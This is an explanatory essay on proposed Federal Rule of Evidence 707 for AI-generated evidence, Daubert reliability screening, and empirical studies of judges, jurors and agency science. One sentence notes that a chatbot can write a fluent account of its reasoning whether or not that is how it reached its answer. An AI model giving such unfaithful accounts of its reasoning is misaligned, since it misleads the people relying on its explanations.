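Part (c) requires reasonable notice before trial, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need such evidence. The notice requirement could be important because judges seldom examine evidence that nobody contests, and a defense lawyer who first hears of an AI tool mid-trial has little time to find out what to ask.

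Part (d) replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that courts already accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps. The Justice Department considered the new exemption too subjective to protect technologies that courts use every day. Roth expected some uncertainty until judges settled on a list.

Part (e) defines artificial intelligence, in the words of a 2020 act of Congress, as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A thermostat arguably meets this definition because it decides when to heat a room, while Horizon, which added up transactions and compared the total with the cash in the branch, arguably does not. Including thermostats would cause no trouble in practice, since nobody needs an expert to read one. Excluding ordinary software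 is more serious, because a faulty accounting program is no easier for a jury to check than a neural network.

Roth had suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions". This would leave out emails and plain copies of a phone's contents, which contain no conclusion by the computer, but would include a calculated shortfall. Judges also wouldn't have to decide whether a program counts as AI, when its developer may describe it one way to customers and another way to courts. This seems a better boundary for a rule about reliability than the one the committee chose.

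### Five matters for the judge

The note lists five matters that a judge would usually consider. They come closer to a practical test for AI than the four conditions do.

The judge should ask whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population in the case. Suppose a face recognition program has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent in tests, but 90 percent of the test photographs show people from one group. The rate might be 0.05 percent for that group and 0.55 percent for everyone else. A defendant from outside the group would then face 11 times the risk of a false match that someone in the group would, and the difference would not be visible in the overall rate.

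The judge should also ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. This was the main dispute in Gissantaner, the STRmix case from Michigan. The note does not define "sufficiently similar", so lawyers would probably argue about it as much as they do now.

The next question is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Cybercheck kept almost no records, so it would have failed on this point.

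Under the note, courts would also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside researchers have access to it, for example through research licenses that are "meaningfully available". Some makers of DNA software have refused such licenses. Under the redraft, a refusal would count against the company whenever someone offered its software's output without an expert, so the company would have a reason to let outsiders run tests whether or not it revealed its source code.

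The last of the five is whether the opponent has been given enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. In the Horizon cases, the defense needed a list of known faults more than a description of the software. The note does not mention such a list, but a judge could reasonably treat it as part of the information the opponent should receive.

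The five matters leave out peer review and general acceptance, although Daubert includes both. Judges could still consider them because the list is not exhaustive. Leaving them out is sensible, since Cybercheck's many customers could have been mistaken for general acceptance. The five matters direct judges toward tests and records, which are harder to obtain through marketing.

### Must someone be able to explain the answer?

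The most difficult passage in the note concerns systems whose results nobody can explain. The committee loosely describes such a system as a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". In a neural network, a training program adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network gives good answers on examples. Engineers can inspect every setting and still not know why a facial recognition network chose one face over another.

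According to the note, if nobody can explain the process, judges should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. On its own, this guidance would exclude most modern AI, but the committee allows the proponent to overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for instance with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

The exception may leave the presumption against unexplained systems with little effect. A proponent needs good validation evidence in nearly every case, because it is one of the five matters. With that evidence, a system is no longer excluded for lacking an explanation, and without it, a judge could exclude the system for that reason alone. The presumption would therefore matter mainly when the validation evidence is weak, where it would favor a system that someone can explain over one with equally weak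 evidence that nobody can explain.

The philosopher Juan Durán has defended computational reliabilism, a view close to the exception. He and Nico Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and he and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). It builds on Alvin Goldman's argument that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, although few can explain how eyesight works. Durán argues that a person can likewise be justified in believing a computer's result without knowing how the computer reached it, provided that the computation is reliable.

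A court has to know that a process is reliable, even though Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know this. Durán and Formanek therefore describe four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can verify that the program carries out its mathematical model correctly and that its results match the world. Researchers can test whether a result holds when they change the model's assumptions. They can also examine the program's past successes and failures. Experts can judge whether the model and its results make sense.

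These are not equally useful in court. Validation is the strongest of them when it uses cases with known answers. Agreement between models can help, as it did in the Anderson case, unless the models share a mistake. A history of success means little unless failures would also have been noticed. Expert approval was the basis of the old Frye test, which had its faults.

People who want explanations have a good argument that error rates can hide flaws. The committee's example of AI evidence is a program that compares two works of art. Suppose its developers trained it on an artist's genuine paintings, all photographed by one museum, and on forgeries photographed by the police. The program might learn to recognize the museum's lighting. If the developers tested it on more photographs from the same two sources, it would score almost perfectly. But it would classify any painting the museum photographed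 as genuine. An explanation of what the program was responding to could expose the flaw.

A reliabilist can answer that the test was bad. If someone photographed new paintings and forgeries under the same lights, the program would score far worse, and nobody would need to look inside it. This is correct, but someone first has to suspect the lighting. Explanations can help testers decide what to test next, so they are valuable even if measured accuracy decides whether the evidence is admitted.

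Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The FBI examiner who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint could point to features that seemed to match. A chatbot can write a fluent account of its reasoning whether or not that is how it reached the answer. Durán and Jongsma add that if a second program explains the first, someone has to establish that the second program is reliable.

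Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty, the generality problem. People can describe the process behind any result in many ways, and each description may have a different error rate. In the face recognition example, the match came from a program that errs in 0.1 percent of cases, but in 0.55 percent for the group to which it was applied. A narrower description, such as "people from this group photographed at night", might have an even higher rate, or too few test cases to give one. Reliabilism alone does not determine which rate counts, and the committee's phrase "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" leaves that choice to the judge.

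A defendant facing prison may also be entitled to an explanation that he can dispute, even from a system that is nearly always right. Courts do not consistently require this of human experts. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison based on black-box studies, although examiners follow no fixed rule for how much similarity is enough. It would be odd to demand a full explanation from a program with a lower measured error rate than theirs. When no test can supply the right answers, as with how much blame 3M deserved for the Houston explosion, the proponent has no error rate to offer, and the jury can assess only the explanation.

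Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing an AI system's diagnosis and still have to decide whether treatment is right for the patient. Similarly, a judge who admits a face match as reliable has not decided that the match is enough to convict.

### Roth's safeguards for machine testimony

Roth had proposed a broader set of protections in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. She argued that when a party asks a jury to believe what a machine reports, the machine is much like a witness. It can be wrong because of how people designed it, what they typed in, how they operated it or what it learned from data. The rules of evidence provide many ways to test a human witness's credibility, such as the oath and cross-examination, but few that work on machines.

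She proposed adding safeguards at several stages, not only when the judge rules on admissibility. Lawmakers could set standards for how developers design certain machines and how operators use them. Before trial, opponents could get access to the machine to run it on other inputs. Judges could screen the output for reliability. At trial, the opponent could challenge the machine by pointing to its earlier errors or inconsistent results, and the judge could instruct the jury about its known weaknesses. For some kinds of machine evidence, the law could require corroboration by independent evidence.

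Rule 707 would adopt only some of this. Its core is the screening for reliability, and the note encourages judges to consider the opponent's access and to instruct the jury. It does not require corroboration, which would have helped most in the Horizon cases. A rule against convicting anyone on a computer-reported shortfall alone would have protected Seema Misra without requiring her lawyers to find a bug. It would also be easy to apply, because the judge would not have to understand the software. But it would make some true accusations impossible to prove, and it works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first, which another report from the same database would not be.

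Roth does not treat her safeguards as an alternative to Rule 707. She told the committee that its redraft dealt well with the public comments, and that admitting AI analysis without any scrutiny under Rule 702 was "untenable".

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin would leave the expert rules unchanged and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He points out that the law already deals with witnesses who repeat what another person told them, and that people are the most complex machines of all. Under his proposal, an officer could not testify to what ChatGPT concluded, just as an officer cannot testify to what a stranger in a bar concluded. Experts would still have to show that any AI they relied on was reliable.

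The committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit for AI systems because nobody can cross-examine them. That could equally be a reason to extend the rule, since courts exclude hearsay largely because the person who made the statement is not there to be cross-examined.

Some AI statements would still be admissible because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. One covers routine business records, and another covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Bellin considers this framework surprisingly well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. One advantage is that trial lawyers already know it and object to hearsay by habit, whereas many rarely raise a Daubert challenge. In a small case with no money for experts, a simple objection would keep out a statement from ChatGPT.

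The exceptions need care, however. Under the federal exception for business records, once the proponent shows that a record is routine, the opponent has to show that it is untrustworthy. Judges usually refuse to treat a document prepared for a lawsuit as a business record, so a Cybercheck report would probably not qualify. But a company's accounting software produces its figures routinely. If the shortfalls Horizon reported had counted as AI statements, this exception might have admitted them and left sub-postmasters to find the faults, much as the English presumption did.

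The exception for trustworthy statements puts the burden on the proponent, but the judge still has to decide what makes an AI statement trustworthy. The best evidence would again be a validation study on similar cases, along with good records and independent testing. Bellin's proposal would exclude careless uses of AI more simply than Rule 707 would, but for serious uses, such as face recognition, judges would probably ask many of the same questions.

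### After the October 2026 meeting

The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft for another round of comments. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it first with technical experts and practicing lawyers at their fall meeting, in Boston on October 15. They also planned to discuss fabricated recordings, which raise a separate question of authenticity. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the meeting was to consider whether the rules were needed at all.

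Public accounts do not make clear what the committee decided about Rule 707 at the meeting, but the rule's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules because of the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract, published on the day of the meeting, says the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is accurate for the 2025 text, which the committee gave up, but the redraft was still on its agenda.

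No version of Rule 707 is in force, and in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The committee would have to publish the redraft, collect comments and send a final text through several levels of approval. A rule about AI written in 2026 would therefore first apply to the systems of late 2029 or later. The delay favors wording like Roth's, which depends on what a program's output is used for rather than how the program works. It also makes the five matters in the note useful now, since judges can already ask about validation, records and independent testing.

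State courts often copy the federal rules, so the delay affects them too. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *Agenda* (2025) lists Rule 707 for December 2025, but the committee was discussing the federal draft, not adopting it. Bellin notes that the states have not reached a consensus of their own. In the meantime, individual judges can set requirements for their own courtrooms, as Judge Schopf did in Saratoga County when he called for a hearing on AI-generated evidence. Ontario may move faster than the American federal courts. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases and expected to have the text ready in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

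## How well judges and juries have applied the test

Rule 707 would give judges another list of questions about reliability. When the Supreme Court decided Daubert in 1993, Chief Justice William Rehnquist doubted that judges could handle such questions. He agreed that the Frye test no longer applied in federal courts but objected to the majority's general advice about science. He was "at a loss" to know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on whether it was falsifiable, and he suspected that some federal judges would be too. He accepted that judges had some duty to screen experts, but he did not think Rule 702 required or allowed them to become "amateur scientists".

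The majority was confident that judges could apply the test. Judge Kozinski, who had to apply it to the Bendectin experts, wrote that his court would "take a deep breath and proceed with this heady task". Since then, researchers have surveyed judges, given them flawed studies to assess and counted their rulings.

### What judges understand

For *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) asked a representative sample of 400 state judges what the Daubert factors meant and how they would apply them. Only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4 percent a clear understanding of error rates.

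The figure for error rates is more worrying than the one for falsifiability. A judge can decide most cases without a theory of falsifiability, but one who does not understand error rates cannot tell a measured rate from an expert's boast. In Judicature's *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking a witness for the error rate of his method. The witness said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. That judge saw the problem at once. Judges who could not define an error rate for an interviewer might also recognize a bad answer in court, especially if the opposing lawyer pointed it out.

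In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked judges to read about a psychologist's research and decide whether to admit it. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about one with a planted flaw, such as a missing control group or a confound, which is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

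Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the testimony, regardless of whether the study was sound or had been published in a journal. If judges admit 17 percent of sound studies and 17 percent of flawed ones, the jury hears less evidence, but its average quality is no better. Judges with scientific training did somewhat better, rating the sound study higher and the study with the confound lower than untrained judges did.

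### Did Daubert change anything?

Daubert made lawyers and judges argue more about experts. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found 416 federal appeals opinions that cited Daubert in the six years after the decision, compared with 21 that cited Frye in the six years before it. In federal trial courts, the number of such opinions in noncriminal cases rose from 17 to 584. Most, but not all, of the opinions citing Daubert concerned the reliability of experts.

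Judges also reported being stricter in 1998 than in 1991. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all active federal trial judges in both years about their latest civil trial with expert witnesses, and 65 and 51 percent responded, respectively. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) report in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* that judges were more likely in 1998 to examine expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it.

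Dixon and Gill (2002), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, reached a similar conclusion from a sample of federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. According to the summary of their findings in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a later survey of judges, the chance that reliability would become an issue rose from between 68 and 71 percent in the four years before Daubert to between 76 and 89 percent in the four years after it. Judges also became more likely to find an expert unreliable.

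Exclusion rates are hard to interpret because lawyers respond to them. If judges become stricter, lawyers may stop offering their weakest experts, and the exclusion rate can fall even though the standard has risen. Opponents may also start challenging good experts in the hope that a judge will wrongly exclude some of them. The rates do not show whether judges excluded the right experts, since nobody has an independent way to check which disputed testimony was sound.

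Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tried to avoid these problems by studying where defendants wanted their cases heard. A defendant sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court (removal), and all federal courts use Daubert. If defendants believed that Daubert kept out more of the plaintiffs' experts than Frye did, they should have been more eager to remove cases from the courts of Frye states, and less eager once a state adopted Daubert. Cheng and Yoon used data from several sources, including the courts of New York and Connecticut, and found that a state's choice of test made no difference in tort cases (*Does Frye or Daubert Matter*, 2005).

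As Cheng and Yoon point out, Daubert may still have made judges more alert to bad science, whatever test their state used. Removal is also an indirect measure, because it reflects what lawyers expect and defendants have other reasons to prefer a federal court. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito also used removal rates in a later study, and concluded that parties to civil cases did see Daubert as the stricter test.

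If the wording of the test matters less than expected, one reason may be that judges do not follow it closely. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup, Penrod and colleagues, 2002) found that in criminal cases, judges paid less attention to the Daubert factors than to the expert's credentials, earlier rulings on the same kind of evidence, and general acceptance, which is the Frye test.

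The Daubert factors are also hard to apply to most of the experts judges see. Of the 1,281 experts in the 1998 trials that Krafka and colleagues examined, about 43 percent were medical or mental health specialists and 12 percent were economists. Fewer than 8 percent came from scientific specialties such as chemistry and toxicology. A surgeon who explains what caused one patient's injury may have no error rate to report, so a judge might understandably look at the surgeon's experience instead. Judges have less reason to rely on experience with fingerprint or firearm examiners, who make the same kind of comparison many times and can be tested on it.

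### Civil defendants win, criminal defendants lose

Rule 702 applies in both civil and criminal cases in federal court, and Risinger wanted to know whether judges applied it equally strictly in each. He read every criminal case that cited Daubert up to August 1999, and an assistant read half of the civil ones. The table shows how often challenges to experts succeeded.

| Who challenged whose expert | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
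|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendant challenged prosecution's | 6 of 67 | 0 of 12 (1 expert restricted) | 50 of 211 |
| Prosecution challenged criminal defendant's | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | about three-quarters |
| Civil defendant challenged plaintiff's | nearly two-thirds | nearly two-thirds | 40% |

Even the few victories for criminal defendants often had little effect. Only one of the six federal appeals ended with a conviction overturned because the prosecution's evidence was unreliable. That evidence was a portable breath test in a vehicular homicide case. In three others, the judges found that the expert had gone too far but called the error harmless, meaning that it had probably not affected the verdict. When appeals courts ruled that a trial judge had wrongly excluded a defendant's expert, they usually just ordered the hearing that the judge had skipped.

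Risinger did not treat these numbers as proof of bias. Prosecutors may offer better experts than civil plaintiffs do, or criminal defense lawyers may object to everything. The appeals are also a skewed sample. The prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so if a judge excludes its expert and the jury acquits, the ruling never reaches an appeals court. Appeals judges also defer to the trial judge, so any challenge is less likely to succeed. But the gap was just as wide in the trial courts, where judges have no earlier ruling to defer to.

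In *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant tried to find out why challenges fail by reading more than 850 criminal rulings from states that had adopted the reliability language of Rule 702. Judges said anything about whether the method was reliable, or whether the expert had applied it reliably, in only 229 of the rulings. They discussed the second question in just 30. In 41, they relied mainly on earlier rulings that had admitted similar evidence.

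In this collection, 34 rulings upheld the exclusion of a defense expert and 16 found that a judge should have excluded a prosecution expert. These two numbers alone don't show that judges are unfair. As Garrett and Fabricant point out, a convicted defendant has reason to appeal the exclusion of his expert, while a prosecutor who has won a conviction has no reason to do so. The reasoning in the rulings is better evidence of unfairness, because judges discussed reliability in most detail when they excluded defense experts.

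Bite-mark comparison is a clear example because there is little doubt that it is unreliable. In a 2015 lawsuit by a man whom a jury had wrongly convicted largely on bite-mark evidence, a federal judge in Illinois cited an error rate of 63 percent and doubted that the method could satisfy Rule 702. Four months later, a criminal court in Florida admitted bite-mark evidence under a rule with the same wording. The judge knew of the 63 percent figure but considered it irrelevant because bite-mark analysis was "a comparison-based science".

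Judges have treated fingerprint evidence the same way, though the method is better. Garrett and Fabricant found that nearly every federal appeals court had approved fingerprint evidence, and none had properly applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702. One court relied on a "long history of implicit testing", meaning that examiners had done many cases and reported few mistakes. Another accepted an examiner's statement in 2001 that the error rate was "essentially zero". A decade later, the FBI's black-box study measured a false positive rate of 1 in 604. The judges were right that most fingerprint matches are correct, but they had no evidence of how often examiners err, and their approval gave the profession little reason to measure it.

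A few courts have been more demanding. In a 2017 North Carolina case, a fingerprint examiner could explain her conclusion only by citing her training and experience, and an appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted that conclusion. The court still upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless. In Abruquah, by contrast, the Maryland court ordered a new trial.

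Money probably explains part of the gap. A chemical company facing thousands of lawsuits can pay specialists to look for flaws in the plaintiffs' studies, whereas a public defender may have to ask the judge for money to hire a single expert. Precedent adds to the gap, because an early ruling in a poorly argued case can settle the question for decades.

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was supposed to make judges stricter, and there are signs that it has in civil cases. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit had ruled that jurors should decide whether an expert had applied a sound method properly. In August 2025 the same court held in *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a lawsuit over the weedkiller Roundup, that there is no presumption in favor of admitting experts, and it upheld the exclusion of the plaintiffs' cancer expert. The rulemakers wanted this strictness, but they had reworded part (d) mainly because of forensic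 witnesses in criminal trials, and the ruling again helped a civil defendant.

### What jurors do with expert evidence

Jurors depend on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak testimony, but only 73 percent of the 1998 trials studied by Krafka and colleagues had experts on both sides. The typical trial lasted about 25 hours, and experts testified for about five of them.

Bradley McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a task like the one Kovera and McAuliff had given judges. They read about a child abuse trial in which an expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or when the experimenter's expectations could have affected the results. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera later found that cross-examination could teach mock jurors to notice a missing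 control group. But the lawyer has to notice the flaw first, and many lawyers know no more about research methods than jurors do.

Jurors pay some attention to error rates. In an experiment by Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020), 897 people read testimony in which an expert matched either a fingerprint or a voice to the defendant. Telling them how often examiners make mistakes reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint version but not in the voice version. The participants already distrusted voice comparison, so the error rate may not have surprised them.

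This gives some support to PCAST's advice that examiners should report error rates, but it shows only that jurors react to hearing about errors. To use the information well, they would have to react much more to a rate of 1 in 18 than to 1 in 604, and combine the rate with the other evidence in the case. Mock jurors who read a few pages online also do not deliberate with eleven others or decide whether a real person goes to prison.

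Experiments on ordinary decisions suggest how jurors might treat AI evidence. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. If jurors behave similarly, they might trust an AI claim too much when nobody challenges it and too little after a lawyer shows them one striking mistake, regardless of the system's error rate.

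### Training, manuals and neutral experts

The simplest reply to Rehnquist is to teach judges some science. CSAFE, a forensic statistics research center, surveyed judges about their training and reported that those with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence (CSAFE, 2025). On average, judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lawyers, lay people and even some forensic practitioners.

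The survey cannot show that training caused the difference, because skeptical judges may be more likely to sign up for courses. Judges can also exclude more evidence without excluding the right evidence, as the 17 percent result shows. Kovera and McAuliff's experiment is better evidence for training because the trained judges could partly tell a good study from a bad one. But a week of lectures will not prepare a judge for every subject, from tire failure to DNA software.

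Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes to explain fields such as statistics and epidemiology. Its authors have the advantage of writing before a particular dispute arises and without a client, but they still have to choose what to emphasize. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, a frequent critic of plaintiffs' experts, complains on his blog that nearly all the examples of misconduct in a new chapter on how science works come from manufacturing industry (Schachtman Law). He credits the chapter with explaining preregistration (publishing a plan of analysis before collecting data), which the previous edition left out.

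A judge who needs help with a particular case can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. Justice Stephen Breyer encouraged this in his separate opinion in Joiner. The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women claimed that the implants caused immune system diseases. Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996. Two years later, the panel reported that the research did not support the claim.

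Few judges have followed Pointer's example. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 study and found that only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, about half of them only once. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the parties, and somebody has to pay the expert. Jurors may also simply adopt the neutral expert's opinion. This is reasonable if the expert is right, but the judge may be no better able to check this expert than the ones the parties hired. In a dispute over firearm comparison, the choice between a neutral firearms examiner and a neutral statistician could largely decide the result.

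### Deferring to what the experts believe

Cheng now thinks that teaching judges and jurors is the wrong approach. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he argues that courts should scrap Daubert because it requires lay people to make expert judgments, which they are "epistemically incompetent" to make. He would have them decide, for example, whether the relevant expert community believes that a drug causes birth defects, rather than whether it does.

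Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, explain that Cheng's rule would end Daubert hearings and require judges and juries to follow the expert consensus in their verdicts. Under Frye, a jury could still reject the conclusion of an expert whose method specialists accepted, but Cheng's rule would not let it reject a conclusion that the experts as a group accepted.

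The rule would have made the Bendectin case easy, because even a juror who knew no epidemiology could have seen that the published research went against the children's claim. Nobody would have had to decide whether a reanalysis of old data was sound, and the children's lawyers would have gained nothing by finding a few experts who disagreed with everyone else.

Cheng's rule works less well when the experts have an interest in the answer. The Florida judge who admitted bite-mark evidence counted only bite-mark examiners as the relevant community, and they accepted their own method. Firearm examiners would likewise say that they can identify a gun. A supporter of the rule can reply that the community should include statisticians and other scientists who study error rates, many of whom would disagree with the examiners. That is a good answer, but the judge must then decide who belongs to the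 community, and this choice may settle the case. To choose well, the judge has to understand why a statistician's opinion about bite marks might be worth more than a dentist's, which is close to the kind of judgment Cheng wanted judges to avoid.

A second difficulty is that experts may not yet have a shared view on a new question. The court could then rule against whichever side has to prove the point. That would have given the right result for Cybercheck, which hardly anyone outside the company had studied. But it would be harsh on a worker with an unusual illness who was exposed to a chemical nobody had tested, particularly if the manufacturer had chosen not to test it. The alternative is to let the jury choose between each side's experts, which brings back the problem Cheng set out to solve.

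Critics also doubt that lay people can recognize a consensus reliably. A party could hire witnesses to say that the field is divided, and jurors might believe them. Robert Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, shares Cheng's interest in consensus but would keep an admissibility hearing, where the judge would use the state of expert opinion to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should get. Schachtman objects more strongly. In *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, he points out that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702 all treated gatekeeping by judges as important to finding the facts.

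Finally, experts often have a consensus about a method or a general question but not about the case in court. Engineers, for example, had no collective opinion about the tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan. Somebody would still have to decide whether the expert had applied the accepted method properly, and under Cheng's rule a judge would not hold a hearing beforehand to check.

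## Evidence tests for government agencies, from the Information Quality Act to the FDA's AI guidance

Judges have to assess science without much training in it, but government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employ scientists to do this. People who dislike an agency's decision still often say it relied on weak studies. Since 2000, Congress, some lawyers and the Trump administration have tried to hold agencies to standards that resemble the Daubert factors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a different kind of test for the AI models that drug companies use, in which the evidence a company must supply depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

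### Correction requests under the Information Quality Act

The Information Quality Act, also called the Data Quality Act, is a short passage in a long spending law that Congress passed in December 2000. It required the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to write guidelines for the quality of the information that agencies publish. In Environmental Law Reporter's *Learning to Live With the Data Quality Act* (2003), the transcript of a lawyers' conference, University of Texas law professor Wendy Wagner complains that Congress left no record of what it meant.

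The guidelines set the strictest standard for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. Agencies should be open enough about the data and methods behind it for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. People affected by a mistake can ask the agency to correct it. If the agency refuses, they can appeal, but only to the same agency.

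Under the Information Quality Act, unlike in a Daubert hearing, the person who objects has to show that the agency is wrong, and the agency decides whether that person has succeeded. Courts have offered little help to people who object. In 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade group, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged federal health officials' statements about salt and blood pressure and asked for more of the data from the trial behind them. The officials refused, and in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the groups' lawsuit because the Act does not give anyone a legal right to accurate information.

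*Government Misinformation* (Bakst, 2021), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that the Information Quality Act has not worked as intended, largely because nobody can hold agencies to it. Opponents of judicial review reply that it would have judges decide policy questions that belong to agencies, and would bring more cases than courts could handle.

A request can still matter even if no court will enforce it. In 2002 a lobbying group and corn growers asked the EPA to stop stating that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones, because the government had not yet approved a test for such effects. The next year, the EPA allowed farmers to keep using atrazine and said that hormone disruption could not yet be a basis for regulation without an accepted test. It might have done so without the request. In 2007, after reviewing larger studies that the manufacturer had paid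 for, the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm frogs' sexual development. The objectors may therefore have been right about the science, but their argument depended only on the lack of an approved test, so it would have worked just as well if atrazine had been harmful.

Rick Weiss of *The Washington Post* counted 39 requests with potentially broad effects in the first 20 months, and industry had filed 32 of them. The Act mainly helped people who could afford to look for mistakes, though that does not make their requests wrong.

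### The regulatory Daubert proposal

Courts review agencies' rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. Judges defer to agencies most on difficult scientific predictions.

*Regulatory Daubert* (Raul and Dwyer, 2003) proposed that judges use Daubert's principles in this review, testing an agency's methods as they already test an expert's. Raul was a partner at a Washington law firm, and Dwyer was a consultant to the firm. They pointed out that private parties in a lawsuit are entitled to sound science, and thought the public should have the same assurance about national policy, which affects far more people.

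Agencies can rely on evidence few trial judges would accept. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Social Security Administration had to decide whether a former construction worker with a bad back could do other jobs. An expert testified that there were 240,000 suitable jobs as bench assemblers and 120,000 as sorters, but refused to show the private surveys behind these numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. The worker lost part of his benefits because of figures he had no way to check.

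### Wagner and McGarity's reply

The proposal appeared in *Science in the Regulatory Process* (Law and Contemporary Problems, 2003), along with replies from Wagner and her Texas colleague Thomas McGarity. Wagner saw no good evidence that agencies regularly used bad science. She thought most complaints about an agency's science were really about its policy, such as how cautious it should be when studies leave room for doubt. A stricter test of the science cannot settle how cautious an agency should be.

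McGarity worried about how judges would apply the test, since the Supreme Court had taken the studies in *Joiner* one at a time. Regulators usually consider all the studies together, because several studies with different flaws can support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. Under a regulatory *Daubert*, a company could attack the studies one by one until none was left to support the agency's conclusion.

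Lead in gasoline shows the danger of requiring conclusive proof before an agency can act. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld an EPA order to reduce the lead, although no single study proved that lead from exhaust fumes was harming people. The judges looked at the evidence as a whole and accepted that an agency whose job is to prevent harm cannot wait for certainty. Later research showed that lead damages children's brains even at levels that were common in 1976.

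A regulator can be right to act on a risk that is less likely than not. Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is harmful, *H* the yearly damage if it is, and *C* the yearly cost of banning it. If a ban would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile on average when

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose banning a chemical would cost $100 million a year, and the chemical, if harmful, would cause $1 billion a year in damage. The ban is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If the probability is 30 percent, waiting for proof that harm is more likely than not saves $100 million a year but allows an average of $300 million a year in damage. The manufacturer keeps its sales while the argument lasts, even if the chemical turns out to be harmful, so it gains from every new objection to the studies.

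Regulators need stronger evidence when a ban would cost more. If the ban cost $900 million, the probability would have to exceed 90 percent. Delay can also harm the public, as when a regulator demands more proof before approving a drug that works.

A better answer from supporters of a regulatory Daubert is that Daubert requires only a reliable method, not certainty. An agency could use a sound method to estimate that a chemical has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and then explain why that is enough for a ban. In principle, a judge could be strict about the reliability of the estimate while leaving the agency to decide what probability justifies action. McGarity worries that judges would not keep these two questions separate, and *Joiner* gives him some reason to worry.

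Even some supporters of using Daubert in court doubt that it would improve regulation. Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, argues that there is little reason to think judges handle scientific questions better than agencies do. He also thinks much of the criticism of agency science is really about the legal standards agencies apply. Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* adds that some laws require agencies to take precautions before the evidence amounts to knowledge, in which case the critics' disagreement is with Congress.

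### The EPA's open-data rule

In January 2021, two weeks before the end of President Trump's first term, the EPA adopted a rule requiring it to give more consideration to studies whose underlying data were available for others to reanalyze. The rule applied to dose-response studies, which measure how harm changes with the amount of exposure, when they were central to an important regulation. The head of the agency could make exceptions.

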